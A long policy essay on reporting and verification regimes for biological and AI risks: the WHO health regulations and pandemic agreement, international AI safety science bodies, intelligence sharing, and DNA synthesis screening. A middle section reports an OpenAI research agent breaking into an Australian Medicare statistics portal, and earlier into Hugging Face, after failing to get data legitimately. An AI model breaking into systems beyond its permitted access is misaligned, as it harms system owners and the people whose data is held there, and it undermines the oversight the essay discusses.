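The International Health Regulations require less information than the BWC returns, but countries have a legal duty to report it and must do so quickly. The regulations bind almost every country and work through the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency. A report goes through four steps.

1. National officials assess an urgent event within 48 hours of hearing about it.
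2. They ask whether its health impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Two positive answers oblige the government to report. A few diseases, such as smallpox, require a report every time.
3. The government notifies WHO within 24 hours of completing the assessment, and continues to send details.
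4. If WHO hears of an event from somebody else, it asks the government, which has 24 hours to give a first reply.

WHO's members amended the regulations in 2024, and the amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025. The amendments kept this timetable but added a "pandemic emergency", a level of alert above the existing international health emergency, and a committee to help governments carry out their duties. WHO still has no inspectors who can enter a country uninvited and no power to fine a government that fails to report.

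The fourth step matters most when a government is reluctant. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China noticed a public statement by Wuhan's health commission about pneumonia cases. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information the next day and received it on 3 January, later than the regulations allow. WHO did not have to prove a violation before asking, but it had no way to get a faster or fuller answer.

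Governments have a strong reason to hesitate before reporting an outbreak, because other countries may punish them for it. South African scientists announced the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. The International Health Regulations require governments that impose such restrictions to explain them to WHO, which can ask them to reconsider but cannot force them to lift the restrictions.

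Suppose that nine out of ten worrying clusters of disease die out by themselves within a week, and that each report costs a country $1 billion in trade and tourism. A government that reports all ten immediately loses $10 billion and will seem to have panicked nine times. If it waits a week each time, it has to report only the tenth and saves $9 billion. The delay in that case may cost the world far more than $9 billion, but most of the loss falls on other countries. A government that counts only its own losses will therefore wait, unless it expects WHO to hear of the outbreak anyway or gets something in return for reporting it.

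### Samples in exchange for vaccines

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which governments adopted in May 2025, would give countries something in return for sharing. The bargain goes back to 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories, complaining that foreign companies used them to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford. WHO's members settled the dispute in 2011 with a framework that covers only influenza, under which manufacturers that receive samples promise WHO part of any pandemic vaccine they produce. Those promises remain untested because there has been no influenza pandemic since.

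The new agreement would extend the exchange to other pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20% of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests as they were made. It would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices. Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement, sets out these terms in *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) and acknowledges that WHO would get no power to impose lockdowns or vaccination.

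None of this is in force. The details belong in an annex on access to pathogens and sharing of benefits, which countries must adopt before they can sign the agreement. They missed their original deadline of May 2026. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Negotiators plan three more rounds between January and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). After signature, sixty countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

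The main dispute is about who must give something in return for using the data. Cullinan (2026) reported in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that almost every regional bloc that spoke at the September round demanded binding contracts with drug companies. Developed countries want to allow anonymous access to the genetic sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Researchers work faster without paperwork, which is an advantage in an outbreak. But WHO can't collect vaccines from a company if it doesn't know the company used the data. A poor country would then bear the burden of reporting with no assurance of getting anything for it.

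The United States makes this harder to solve. It says its withdrawal from WHO took effect on 22 January 2026, and it has rejected the 2024 amendments to the health regulations. An annex cannot oblige a government outside the agreement to share samples or to make its companies share vaccines. American companies could still sign contracts with WHO, and would have a reason to if that were the only way to get the samples and sequences. If access is anonymous, they can use the data without taking on any obligation. The American absence therefore strengthens the developing countries' case for contracts, but it also removes a government that might have pressed its companies to accept them.

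### Shared science on AI

Governments have nothing like the health regulations for AI. They have built up scientific cooperation instead, and almost all of it is voluntary.

In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union launched a network of government institutes that study and test advanced AI. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. The group renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Several members have run tests together. Singapore led one exercise that tested two open-weight models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 translated prompts, and found that the models' safeguards varied by language. The models were already public, so no company had to reveal anything. A later exercise tested whether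 AI agents would leak sensitive information, help with fraud or carry out cyberattacks, though its main purpose was to learn how to run such tests.

The network can spread a good testing method quickly, but it cannot make a company hand over a model or make a member publish a result. Some members have powers of their own. The European Commission, for example, can demand documents from developers under EU law, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute depends on access that companies agree to give.

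The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, is written for a broader readership. More than 100 experts contributed under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers nominated by over thirty governments and international bodies. It reviews the evidence and leaves policy to governments. It found that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The experts had no right to see unpublished tests, so on questions like this they relied heavily on what companies chose to disclose.

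In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its forty members serve as individuals and write a yearly summary of research on civilian AI for governments to discuss. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel can request evidence from companies and states but cannot require it. Its advantage over the network is that it answers to nearly every government, including China's.

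These reports may help rivals argue from the same facts, which has some value before a negotiation, but they come out too slowly to warn anyone. A government can learn from a yearly survey that AI agents sometimes break into computers, but not that one has just broken into its own.

### A warning that took 84 days

On 18 June 2026 US time, early on 19 June in Australia, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI researchers had asked the agent, which was built on an internal model without the usual safeguards, to study public spending on medicine. It turned to the portal after failing to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency. The agent read both public and non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

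OpenAI found the breach in August while reviewing old training and test runs after the discovery that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, and the company e-mailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes almost a hundred pages of official messages that show what happened next.

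| Delay | Length | Duty that would have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's record of it, 18 June to 12 August | 55 days | Developers must review what their agents do within a fixed time |
| From that record to the e-mail, 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | Developers must tell the victim within a fixed time of finding a breach |
| From the e-mail to the national cyber security coordinator, 10 to 19 September | 9 days | Agencies must pass such reports to a central office at once |

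The first delay, before OpenAI noticed the breach, was the longest. A duty to report would not have shortened it, because a company can't report what it has not noticed. Services Australia had not noticed the breach either, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that it might never have been discovered without the company's e-mail. Shortening this delay requires a duty to monitor. Checking afterwards is expensive. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on its search, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported, and had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents. Its new promise to monitor models more closely during training might catch the next case sooner, but nobody outside the company can yet hold it to that promise.

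A deadline would have prevented most of the second delay. Australia already requires many businesses to report a ransom payment to hackers within 72 hours, according to the consultancy Protiviti (2026). The same limit, counted from 12 August, would have brought the warning by 15 August, 26 days earlier. Kwon said the company had waited because it wanted more facts, but conceded that it is "better to inform even with partial information". A sensible rule would require a short notice first and a full account later, much as the health regulations do.

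The e-mail then went to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, but nobody opened it for almost 36 hours. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September, told Australia's cyber intelligence agency that afternoon and took the portal offline at 6 pm. The prime minister's office, the cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute heard four days later. ANAO, the national audit office, had previously examined how Services Australia handled cyber incidents, and the agency had accepted ten recommendations. Even a prompt warning needs someone ready to receive it, and a duty on the sender alone would not have helped with that.

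No law required OpenAI to disclose the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to Parliament that such notices were voluntary and said they would welcome a legal duty, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. An official review recommended that the government "consider" compulsory reporting with a time limit, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese went further on 10 November and said Australia would require it. He plans to bring a bill to Parliament in 2027 and to create a regulator that can impose penalties and oversee security during model development. The government has not yet chosen the reporting deadline, but it expects to give companies that meet it some protection from penalties, which should make honest reporting less risky.

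The case supports information sharing in one respect, since no inspector was looking and Australia learned of the breach only because a foreign company volunteered the information. It also suggests that voluntary sharing is slow when the news embarrasses the sender. Australia's planned law will be easiest to enforce against companies that do business there. A developer with no Australian customers could ignore it. The health regulations would require that developer's government to report an outbreak, but no rule requires it to pass on a warning of this kind. The incident channel that the United States and China are discussing might carry such warnings between those two countries, and allied intelligence services exchange some privately, but neither arrangement covers every country.

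### Reports that reveal too much

Some information is dangerous to share. A return that lists a country's biodefence laboratories may help an enemy choose targets, which gives members a reason to restrict access. Genetic sequences are dual use, so it matters who holds them. Negotiators on the WHO annex are still working out which laboratories and databases should belong to the system, according to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*. In the dispute over anonymous access, developing countries want to know who uses the data so that they can claim vaccines. A record of users would also help investigators if somebody misused the data.

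The hazard in an AI incident is often an unrepaired flaw. Publishing the details of the Medicare breach before 15 September would have shown others how to get into a portal that was still online. OpenAI's scheme for reporting incidents, published six days after the e-mail to Services Australia, puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track". Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* reports that the scheme promises an initial public notice of these cases "as soon as possible", with no fixed number of days. While a flaw remains open, it is reasonable to tell the victim privately and wait to tell the public.

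After the repair, however, the company and the victim may both prefer to say nothing, to avoid embarrassment. On 18 September, three days after the portal went offline, the security chief of Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither would publish anything without the other's consent. He may only have wanted time to finish the investigation. But other agencies with similar weaknesses needed the warning too, and a private agreement between the company and the victim gives them no right to it. A compulsory report to a national office would give them that right, because the office could warn them without naming the victim.

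## The case for stronger national and allied intelligence

A government that secretly breaks a treaty will not report itself, so supporters of stronger intelligence want their own country to be able to detect violations itself. Spies and satellite operators don't need the consent of the state they are watching, so neither the Security Council veto nor the vetoes in MIRI's draft agreement can block their work.

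Supporters also argue that intelligence can give warning before anyone is hurt. The health regulations begin to work only once people are ill, but an intelligence service that learns of a plot while the plotters are still hiring scientists gives the police time to stop it. *The Changing Proliferation Threat and the Intelligence Response* makes this argument about biological threats. It is a chapter of the 2005 report of the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed after American agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. One health official told the Commission that the government needed to "move upstream from the event". The Commission found that the government had spent heavily on biodefence since the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, but that only a fraction of the money had gone into new ways of collecting intelligence.

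International inspectors also need intelligence from governments, as the IAEA did in North Korea. In the 1990s, foreign governments gave UN inspectors in Iraq import records showing that the country had bought far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. An inspectorate has no agents and cannot search a supplier's records in another country, so people who favour treaties have a reason to fund intelligence as well.

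### What each method can find

| Method | At a suspected weapons laboratory | At a large AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Human sources: insiders who report secretly | The purpose of the work | Plans, safety problems and the real use of a data centre |
| Signals: intercepted communications | Links between scientists, suppliers and the military | Links between a company and its government |
| Imagery: pictures from satellites and aircraft | Construction, guards and traffic | The size of a site, its cooling and its power supply |
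| Open sources: papers, patents, job advertisements and trade records | Who works on what, and with which equipment | Hiring, chip purchases, research and released models |
| Medical intelligence: the study of health threats abroad | Unusual illness near a site | Nothing direct, though it may reveal an outbreak that AI helped to cause |

Biology is the harder target because whether work breaks the BWC depends on its purpose, which a photograph cannot show. The Commission added that biological materials lack signs a detector could recognise. It concluded that traditional collection methods worked badly or not at all against biological threats.

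A large AI project is much easier to locate than a pathogen project because of its chips and electricity use, and its staff's papers and job changes offer further clues. But satellite images don't show what a model can do, and the finished model is a file, as hard to detect from outside as a test tube. In both fields, intelligence agencies usually need human sources to answer the most important questions.

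A hypothetical example shows how much the lack of distinctive signs matters. Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant laboratories, five of which do weapons work, and analysts look for a warning sign that appears at 80% of the weapons laboratories and 2% of the others.

- The sign picks out four weapons laboratories and about 200 innocent ones. A laboratory on the list has only a 2% chance of being guilty.
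- Analysts then check the list against a different kind of source that is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes. About three weapons laboratories and four innocent ones show both signs, so the chance rises to 44%.

Inspectors could visit seven laboratories in a few weeks, but the shorter list misses about two of the five guilty laboratories. The improvement also depends on the two sources being independent. If both reports come from the same unreliable informant, the second adds nothing, and analysts may not realise this when services hide their sources from one another.

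### What the WMD Commission proposed for biology

The Commission judged that American agencies were less prepared for biological weapons than for any other threat that could cause mass casualties. One reason was a lack of experts. An analyst studying a foreign nuclear programme could consult thousands of Americans who did similar work every day, but no American had worked on an offensive biological programme for 35 years.

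The Commission therefore wanted a paid advisory group of leading biologists, modeled on JASON, an elite group of scientists that the Defense Department founded when the physicists of the Second World War were growing old. Other biologists and doctors would review intelligence analysis part-time. The government would also fund one- or two-year research fellowships, and scholarships for graduate students who agreed to work in intelligence afterwards.

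The Commission also asked for a targeting strategy, a plan for deciding which people and places to investigate. Agencies would agree on warning signs and use them to search customs and export records alongside their own secret files. Collectors would then concentrate on the matches. At the CIA, one office followed bioterrorists, another followed most state programmes, and regional divisions covered the rest, so all of them could easily miss a suspect. The Commission wanted one official in a new National Counter Proliferation Center to direct the whole effort.

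The Commission's most original idea was to use regulation to gather information. It thought inspections were valuable but saw little prospect of a biological inspectorate, so it turned to trade law for some of the same benefits. American laboratories with dangerous pathogens already had to meet security standards and supply data about their facilities. The United States could require the same of foreign companies that did business with it. Companies that cooperated would get faster customs clearance, and those that refused might lose some patent protection or face costlier inspections.

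This would have helped in the invented example, because every honest return removes an innocent laboratory from the list of suspects. It would have done less to expose a guilty one, because a military laboratory has no American customers to lose and would stay out, although companies that supplied it might take part.

The Commission also urged Washington to press other countries to make biological weapons a crime, as a 2004 UN Security Council resolution already required. It reasoned that foreign services are more willing to help when a suspect has broken their own country's law.

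### What became of the proposals

Bush accepted most of the Commission's recommendations within three months. In June 2005 he signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the assets of people who help spread weapons of mass destruction. The new counterproliferation centre opened the same year as part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which Congress had created to coordinate the American spy agencies. ODNI later set up a group of outside biologists to advise it. The plan for foreign laboratories made much less progress, and no American law generally requires them to send data about their facilities to the US government.

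Contact between intelligence officers and health officials stayed weak. In 2005 an official at the National Institutes of Health, which funds much American vaccine research, told the Commission that the agency had no regular way to receive and assess intelligence on biological weapons. *Department of Defense and Intelligence Community Preparedness for Biological Threats* (2022), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that the Pentagon's National Center for Medical Intelligence lacked clear responsibilities for distributing its work and often relied on personal contacts. One official thought the lack of formal links with health agencies had slowed the response to COVID-19.

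GAO made nine recommendations in early 2022, three each on biodefence, medical intelligence and protecting Americans' genetic data from China. By September the agencies had carried out none of them. A few months is not long for a large bureaucracy, and the Pentagon did publish a review of its biodefence in August 2023, so the repeated complaint about medical intelligence is stronger evidence of neglect than the agencies' failure to carry out the nine recommendations by September.

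The organisation meant to coordinate this work has since shrunk. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced deep cuts at ODNI and said it would move the functions of several centres to other offices, including the Commission's counterproliferation centre, by then renamed the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center. That centre was in its last weeks by April 2026, according to Intelligence Online's *Comment le renseignement américain s'attaque au défi des biotechnologies* (2026), although the agencies were also reorganising to cover biology better and keep up with China's progress.

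ODNI shrank from about 2,000 employees at the start of Trump's second term to little more than half that by the summer of 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*. About 20 people had left its National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments on subjects such as the origin of COVID-19. *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) reported that the White House had also cut its biosecurity team, which had as many as 30 people at the end of the Biden administration, and by August 2026 was trying to rebuild its defences against bioweapons.

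There is a reasonable case for a smaller ODNI if it is a strong coordinator. The Cipher Brief's *DNI Day Two* proposes that ODNI coordinate the agencies and leave spying and analysis to them. Many of the people who left ODNI in 2026 returned to the agencies that had lent them, so the government kept their skills. But the Commission complained that biology fell between offices inside those agencies, and sending specialists back without a strong coordinator could recreate that gap.

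### The Five Eyes

The United States shares intelligence most closely with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. These five countries, known as the Five Eyes, began by pooling intercepted signals after the Second World War. Patrick Walsh, an Australian academic and former intelligence analyst, examined how they handle biological threats in *Intelligence, Biosecurity and Bioterrorism* (2018) and in a 2020 article on health intelligence. He considers leadership, governance and closer ties to scientists central to improving their work.

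The five countries organise the work differently. The United States has a dedicated medical intelligence centre and large national laboratories. Britain set up a Joint Biosecurity Centre during the COVID-19 pandemic to bring intelligence methods into public health, then merged it into a new health security agency in 2021. Canada's public health agency runs a network that searches the world's news for signs of outbreaks, but the network stopped sending international alerts in 2019, months before COVID-19 appeared. Australia has an office that coordinates all its intelligence agencies. New Zealand's services are small and depend heavily on the other four.

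An alliance gives a small country intelligence it could never collect itself. It also makes all five members vulnerable to decisions in Washington, because the other four could not quickly replace American satellites or medical analysts.

### Who follows foreign AI projects

Several American agencies share this job, and the CIA has the most direct part. Michael Ellis, its deputy director, said in September 2026 that competition with China called for different targets because much of the relevant information is now in the private sector (MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race*). The agency was taking on its largest class of operations officers in 20 years. *CIA कर रही है 20 साल की सबसे बड़ी भर्ती*, a report by the Indian news channel Aaj Tak, describes a growing effort to spy on Chinese companies that work on AI, advanced chips and biotechnology. The CIA wants insiders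 who can supply information it can't get from satellites or hacking.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts signals, has had an AI Security Center since 2023, mainly to protect American systems. It also planned to open a mission centre for AI from October 2026, according to unnamed sources cited in ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026).

Some of the most useful intelligence work doesn't require spying. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Any government can test a foreign model whose developer publishes the weights, but only after its release.

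Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models, and the National Cyber Security Centre, a branch of the signals agency GCHQ, assesses how AI changes the threat from hackers. GCHQ and the foreign intelligence service MI6 have the task of finding out what a foreign company plans to build next, and they disclose little about that work.

Proposals since 2025 would make the American effort more deliberate. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House asked intelligence agencies to collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. In 2026 the House intelligence committee approved a bill that would create a chief AI officer for all the agencies, write the NSA's security centre into law and improve the sharing of information about AI threats and safety (ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*).

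The Senate committee's version, approved in May, would require the director of national intelligence to assess a foreign government before the United States signed an AI agreement with it or approved exports of advanced AI. The assessment would cover the country's export controls, its ties to China and Russia, and the risk that it would pass the technology on, according to IANS's *Ukraine intelligence support stays in focus in US Senate bill*. Negotiators would then know more about their partners, but the agencies could also delay agreements they disliked.

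Much of the new money and reorganisation is instead meant to help agencies use AI themselves. The House bill would fund frontier models to assist with collection and cyber operations, and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed agencies to buy AI faster. Better tools may help analysts search trade records or translate intercepted messages, but an agency's AI office does not necessarily monitor anyone else's AI.

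The same doubt applies to Jay Clayton, who became director of national intelligence in August 2026. In October Trump also put him in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", which has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* His appointment could bring secret knowledge of foreign projects into AI policy. But Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the group has so far concentrated on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly. That is mostly domestic work, and Clayton also has to run a much-reduced ODNI.

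### Learning from companies

AI companies employ many of the people who could judge whether a foreign project is dangerous. The CIA has set up an Office of Corporate Partnerships to give companies a single point of contact. FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI* reports that it has begun working with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX. The article also reports that the CIA used a new purchasing system to make nearly 400 acquisitions within months, when a similar number would once have taken years.

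The CIA buys tools, but intelligence agencies also need regular access to researchers with security clearances who can advise them on what a rival might be building, much as the WMD Commission wanted for biology. The conflict of interest is sharper in AI, because an engineer at an American company who assesses a Chinese competitor has a commercial reason to describe it as dangerous. University advisers could balance this, though few have trained a frontier model.

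Companies also hold evidence. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that Chinese AI companies were distilling American frontier models, which means collecting a model's answers and using them to train another (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). The questions pass through the American developer's servers, so the developer may discover a campaign from its records before any spy learns of it.

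Government and industry need to share information in both directions, and they often don't. In July, former officials told the House intelligence committee that intelligence agencies had not kept pace with China's theft of technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). David Imbordino, an NSA official, has admitted that the government and industry lack trust in each other. Aaj Tak reported that the NSA is considering giving companies more of its warnings before it is fully confident in them. More of those warnings would be wrong, but a company can often check its own systems with little effort, and a warning delayed until the agency is certain may come too late.

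### Why allies hold information back

Agencies keep secrets mainly to protect their sources. If only six people attended a meeting, an accurate account of it may help the host government find the spy, who could then be killed. The agency can remove identifying details before sharing a warning with allies, but those details are often what makes the warning convincing.

Most services also follow the rule of originator control, under which the agency that supplied a piece of information decides who else may see it. If Britain tells the United States about a suspicious laboratory, American officials must ask Britain before they alert the World Health Organization. When an assessment combines reports from four services, any of them can delay its release. Services would share much less without this rule, because each would have to trust everyone its partners might pass the information to. But while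 the rule lets warnings reach close allies quickly, they often never reach the health ministry that needs them.

Scientists also cannot test a finding without seeing the evidence. American agencies have disagreed about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, and outside virologists have no access to the secret reports behind their judgements. Secrecy also limits scrutiny of proposals to reform intelligence. The Commission moved most of its material on biological collection into a classified version and published only the numbers of two recommendations. GAO withheld the details of its advice on genetic data. Outsiders cannot tell whether those proposals were sensible or whether anyone followed them. Advisory groups of scientists with security clearances help, but they are a poor substitute for open criticism because they have few members, who cannot discuss the evidence publicly.

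Publishing intelligence doesn't always solve this. In June 2026, shortly before she left office, Gabbard released files on American funding for more than 120 biological laboratories in over 30 countries, including Ukraine. RFE/RL's *US Releases Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine* could not establish that the files contained anything new. Russia has long accused the United States of using such laboratories to develop weapons. Countries that accept American help with laboratory safety may now wonder what Washington will publish about them.

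Intelligence sharing also depends more on alliances than on need. The Senate bill names Australia, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, South Korea and Thailand as allies for closer cooperation in the Indo-Pacific, and India and Vietnam as partners. An outbreak may begin in a country that is neither an ally nor a partner. Even if that country received a secret warning, it might have no officials cleared to read it and no laboratory it could use to respond. A wealthy ally can supply training and equipment without revealing secrets, and that would help many countries more than access to finished intelligence.

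Access to American intelligence can also end suddenly. The United States paused intelligence support to Ukraine for several days in March 2025. The Senate bill would require that support to continue during the war, which shows the senators thought another pause was possible. Allies that rely on American warnings about pathogens or AI have no guarantee that those warnings will continue.

### Privacy and the risk of abuse

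Civil-liberties groups object that methods for finding secret programmes also collect information about many innocent people. In the invented example, the warning sign led analysts to about 50 innocent laboratories for every guilty one. Analysts might then examine the travel, purchases and messages of each laboratory's employees. The Commission wanted the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security to use its warning signs inside the United States as well.

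Suspicion of scientists can do lasting harm. The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, in 2022 after complaints that it treated researchers with Chinese connections as suspects. If such researchers leave or stop talking to colleagues abroad, the government loses their work and the informal contacts through which it might have learned of something dangerous.

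AI also raises a concern about government power. When the head of the intelligence agencies also leads the government's dealings with AI companies, a request for voluntary cooperation can be hard to refuse. Hundreds of millions of people have private conversations with these companies' chatbots, and the companies might give the agencies much more than evidence of foreign misuse.

In response, supporters point to legal limits and outside oversight. American agencies generally need a court's approval to intercept the communications of a particular person in the United States, and in Britain a judge must approve a minister's interception warrant. Rules can also require agencies to delete irrelevant data and to use what they collect only for stated purposes. Regulation of the kind the Commission proposed is less intrusive than secret surveillance, since a company knows what it has reported and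 can challenge the demand for information.

The bills before Congress would strengthen some of this oversight. The Senate version would expand scrutiny of the agencies' own use of AI, and the committee approved it 14 to 3 (JNS's *Senate panel advances Intelligence Authorization Act*). The House version would stop agencies from hiding financial information from the intelligence committees and give their inspector general more power to investigate fraud and mismanagement. Those changes are useful but deal mainly with money. In January 2025, Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body that examines American surveillance, leaving it with too few members to do its full work.

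These protections apply mostly to people at home. A Chinese engineer or a foreign biologist has little recourse against an American service, and the service may well be breaking the law of the country where it operates. Supporters accept this in exchange for intelligence that doesn't require consent. A rival government objects because an agent who can report on a company's dangerous AI project can also steal its methods. It may respond by closing its laboratories to foreigners and hiding more of its work, which would make both intelligence gathering and cooperation harder.

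## The case for supply controls and deterrence

A company that sells advanced chips or synthetic DNA can refuse a customer, whereas spies have to discover what a rival is doing and inspectors need permission to enter. People who favour supply controls want each government to decide by law who may buy such inputs, and to match its rules with those of other willing governments. They also want to keep their own countries ahead in AI and to make anyone considering an attack expect to end up worse off.

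Supporters' best argument for supply controls and deterrence is that neither needs a rival's consent. The Soviet Union could insist on a Biological Weapons Convention without inspections, and the United States could end the talks on a protocol, because other governments wanted them to take part. But the United States can restrict what American companies sell without another government's agreement. Such a law applies to lone biologists as well as governments, and it limits even a government that has lied about its intentions. It works only where a few companies sell something that buyers cannot easily make for themselves, a condition that advanced AI chips meet better than synthetic DNA does.

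### How suppliers screen orders for DNA

A laboratory that wants a particular gene can send the sequence to a company, which synthesizes the DNA and ships it. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, compares this trade with more than 200 other places where governments might stop someone from making a pathogen, and finds none as promising. An order for DNA shows who the customer is and which sequence they want, whereas an order for pipettes gives no sign of what the customer intends, because every biologist buys them.

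Suppliers therefore use software to compare the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from the US health department, recommends verifying everyone who will receive such material, since the buyer may pass it on. Most matches come from legitimate orders, because vaccine researchers need these sequences too.

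Checking customers costs more than checking sequences. IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost of checking a customer from $14.04 to $1.18 without reducing accuracy. AI also makes sequence checks less reliable, because biologists can use it to design genes that resemble nothing in the databases.

Large DNA suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since the late 2000s. In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who works for one of them, asks Congress to make screening mandatory because a competitor that skips the checks may win the order. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in the same request, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*,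 find such enthusiasm for regulation unusual and warn that large firms can afford compliance more easily than small ones and may benefit from the rules.

### The American rules of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national DNA screening policy that will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main requirements.

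- Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The same applies to benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory.
- Suppliers must verify their customers and run every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, through software that the US standards agency NIST has tested.
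- Suppliers must report suspicious orders to the federal authorities and keep records for at least eight years.
- A benchtop synthesiser must refuse any job that approved software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use on conditions that NIST has verified.
- Violators can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

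The 2024 framework, which this policy replaces, largely relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarizes in Chinese the reactions that *Science* collected from American specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money for all its new work. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected the policy to make misuse harder, but found some of its key wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use. Manufacturers may offer to buy them back but do not have to.

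The largest gap is privately funded research. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier with both federally and privately funded customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to bear the cost. Until Congress passes a law, a later president can also rewrite the policy. Bills in both houses would extend screening to the whole market, and NTI wants their sponsors to merge them early in the Congress that meets in January 2027.

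### When one country does not screen

Supporters of supply controls cannot rely on American law alone, because a buyer refused by one supplier can try another abroad. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide visibly screen their orders, though others may screen without advertising it. Many of the remaining suppliers work in countries whose governments have never considered requiring screening or cannot afford to enforce a rule. Zakaria and colleagues argue that the gap between strict and lax countries widens over time, because strict countries build up expertise while their suppliers lose sales to cheaper and faster competitors elsewhere. In their view, the least strict supplier a buyer can reach determines how well everyone is protected.

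IFP thinks this comparison is misleading. Its counterexample is LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped American police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted it, even though fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars did. IFP wants 80% of DNA suppliers to screen and 90% of them to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Someone who chose a supplier at random would then have a 72% chance (0.8 × 0.9) of being stopped. If only 10% of suppliers screened, the chance would be 9%. IFP's own model also counts people who are deterred from trying and people whom the police trace afterwards. It shows little benefit until coverage passes 50 or 60%, and a substantial benefit at 70 to 80%.

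This argument is persuasive about opportunists but less so about a patient attacker or a government, and it depends on outsiders not knowing which suppliers screen. That uncertainty will be hard to maintain in the United States, where grant-holders need to know which suppliers have certificates. Today's checks are also well below 90%. Researchers who posed as customers found that most of the suppliers they approached, including companies that had pledged to screen, shipped material that a better system would have stopped. Critics disputed the methods of one such study, but IFP reports similar findings from unpublished tests.

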